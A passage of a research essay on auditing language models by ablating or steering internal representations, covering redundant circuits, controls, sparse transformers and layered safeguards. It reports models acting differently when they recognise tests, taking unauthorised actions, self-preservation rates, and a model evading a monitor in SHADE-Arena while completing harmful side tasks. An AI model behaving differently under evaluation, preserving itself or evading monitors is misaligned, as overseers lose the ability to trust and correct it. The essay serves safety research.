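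Readings of this kind show that a representation is present, but a researcher has to change it to learn how much it affects behaviour. The forum writer cheema (2026) raises this objection to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, a judge connected internal signs of evaluation awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the awareness changed what the model did.

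The direction of the effect isn't obvious either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model's activations suggested that it regarded a scenario as fake, and it took an unauthorised action anyway. Suppressing that awareness might make the model behave better.

### Removal as a repair

Developers can use the same interventions to limit what a released model does. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a plan that Anthropic announced in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5. If a classifier detected that someone was using the model to develop frontier language models, Anthropic would degrade the model's answers, possibly with steering vectors, without telling the user. After heavy criticism, Anthropic dropped the hidden version within 48 hours, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic now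 visibly redirects such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Switching from Fable to a weaker model avoids the problem of redundancy. The developer does not have to find every circuit in Fable that supports the unwanted ability, because the weaker model answers instead. This protection fails if the classifier does not recognise the request.

Removing a component or direction inside the model also has side effects. The parameters that Kum and colleagues deleted to eliminate coding ability also mattered for school mathematics. *Selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3*, a small study of the open model Gemma 3, found that steering against a feature for the intent to murder made many more responses break down, while steering against features for evaluation awareness did not. Removing a behaviour that shares its components with many others will also impair those others,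 however precisely the researcher locates it.

How easily the behaviour returns depends on what the researcher changed. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the behaviour can return as soon as the steering stops, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without steering. Deleting weights is harder to reverse, though retraining undid much of Orgad and colleagues' edit and much of Proud and Fram's. Even a very effective intervention may leave the behaviour's sources in place, as removing the shared direction for emergent misalignment did. Refusal of harmful requests also seems to involve several directions in a model's activations, although early research described only one.

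### Tests that redundancy is less likely to fool

The most direct improvement is to remove suspected components together as well as separately, as Gong and colleagues did with GPT-2's name movers and their backups. An auditor with 14 vectors could start by suppressing them all in one run. But if the vectors are perpendicular and equally long, their sum is about 3.7 times as long as any one of them, so steering against all of them at full strength would probably make the output incoherent. Ablating the directions avoids this because it removes only what the activations already contain along those directions.

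The controls for a joint removal should match its effect on the model, not just its length. Two vectors of equal length can change a model's output by very different amounts, so a random vector may look harmless only because it barely changes the output. *SteerCheck* (2026) recommends comparing interventions that change the output probabilities equally, and applies this to 960 interventions. In a test on open-ended answers, steering against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) passed in a DeepSeek model but not in a Qwen model. The study covers one behaviour and one layer per model.

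Auditors also need a control to check that a vector's effect is specific to the concept it is labelled with. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b with sycophancy vectors increased its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming vectors did. An auditor who had tried only the scheming vectors might have reported a special link between scheming and evaluation awareness.

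After the removal, the auditor should search again. In an audit for evaluation awareness, the auditor could train a new probe on the steered model and check whether the probe still separates tests from ordinary use. If it does, the model still has information that could support the old behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that probes can respond to a prompt's format instead of what the researcher means to measure, so the new probe needs prompts in varied formats.

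Strengthening a representation can reveal an influence that ablating it misses. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example with the open model Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing evaluation awareness left the model's rate of self-preservation nearly unchanged, but steering to increase awareness lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. The unsteered model had used words that suggest awareness in only 0.8% of cases, so there was probably little to suppress. Someone who had run only the suppression experiment could have concluded that awareness does not affect this behaviour. It is still unclear whether awareness itself caused the change, since the steering vector may also have represented something else.

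An auditor's results also depend on which inputs and models are tested. Results for the same 14 vectors differed across the three Claude Sonnet 4.5 test sets. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise found that test awareness affected safety differently across open models.

Repeating the experiment across random seeds would show whether a result depends on the task or on one particular training run, as it did for modular addition. Developers cannot afford to train a frontier model several times for this purpose, but they can compare versions saved during training. When Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering had a stronger effect on an earlier version, and with some vectors that version misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. But versions from one run are a poor substitute for different seeds because they share the same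 chance effects from early training.

Finally, researchers can check a method on a model whose hidden dependence they created themselves. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write type hints, which are optional data-type labels in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. They first trained it on documents that described it as behaving this way, to imitate how such a habit might arise naturally. Steering then made the model behave during tests as it would in deployment. The method worked even though the researchers built the steering vector from the original model, before it had learned the habit. This shows that suppressing a model's recognition of tests can reveal behaviour that depends on it. A stronger check would be to give a model two separate cues for recognising tests and see whether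 the method still works when it suppresses only one.

### Models built to have compact circuits

These tests would be easier if each behaviour depended on only a few components. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train such models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

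Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss, holding every node outside it at its average activation. In a sparse model, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same training loss. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks and also necessary, because performance collapsed when the researchers ablated a circuit and left the rest of the model running.

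OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) illustrates this with the task of closing a quotation. A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron detects that there is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Removing so few parts is less likely to damage the model in general than removing more than a thousand of GPT-2's edges, so the failure that follows is better evidence that the circuit has no complete spare.

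The equations for parallel paths suggest why a limit on the number of nonzero weights discourages spare paths. A path with L layers needs at least L nonzero weights, however weak the path is, so two paths use twice as much of the limit as one. This is an inference from simple equations, and the experiment did not compare redundancy directly. Some redundancy also remained. In a few places, Gao and colleagues had to merge nodes by hand because the nodes seemed to do the same job.

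The researchers also used a circuit to predict failures on new inputs. One model decided whether to close a nested list with two brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, which suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal. The complete model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A circuit that predicts mistakes the researchers had not yet seen is much less likely to be an artifact of the search than one that only reproduces known answers.

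Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. At a fixed size, making a model sparser worsens its predictions, although widening it improves its predictions and simplifies its circuits. Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple. Training one chosen skill into removable weights takes far less computation, but the developer has to know in advance which skill to remove.

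Gao and colleagues have also begun to train sparse models whose activations they can translate into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated it into the ordinary model, the ordinary model's answer changed. This shows that the translated signal can influence the ordinary model, but it does not rule out other routes to the same answer.

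### When partial removal may be enough

Developers of commercial models can argue that an edit is worthwhile if it removes most of a behaviour, even if a backup mechanism remains, because they can also monitor the model, restrict its access to other systems, and block dangerous requests before it answers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on several such safeguards. It argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is "likely to be mitigated", but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

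The argument depends on whether the layers fail on the same cases. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 10% of risky situations and a monitor catches 80% of the attempts, so an attempt goes unnoticed in 2% of those situations. Now suppose an edit stops 80% of the attempts. If the monitor catches the same share of the remaining attempts as before, the figure falls to 0.4%. But if the edit stopped exactly the attempts that the monitor would have caught, the figure stays at 2%. This could happen if the developer found the circuit by studying attempts that the monitor had flagged, while a second circuit produced the ones the monitor missed.

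Monitors sometimes miss harmful behaviour. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic instructed Claude Mythos 5.1 to complete a harmful side task without making a monitoring model suspicious. Claude succeeded in 16% to 17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when the monitor could not. Anthropic had searched for the prompts that made Claude stealthiest, so these figures describe a deliberate attack, not ordinary use.

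An audit of the complete system is therefore more informative than separate audits of its layers. Anthropic audited Claude Fable 5.1 this way, with its classifiers active and older models taking over after some blocked requests. Switching to the older models slightly worsened several alignment scores because those models were less well aligned, but they were also less able to help with anything dangerous.

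Partial removal is easiest to justify while the developer controls the model, because the developer can keep the steering switched on, prevent hostile retraining and respond if the behaviour reappears. Once the weights are public, users can retrain the model and switch off the monitors and classifiers, so only the changes to the weights still offer any protection.
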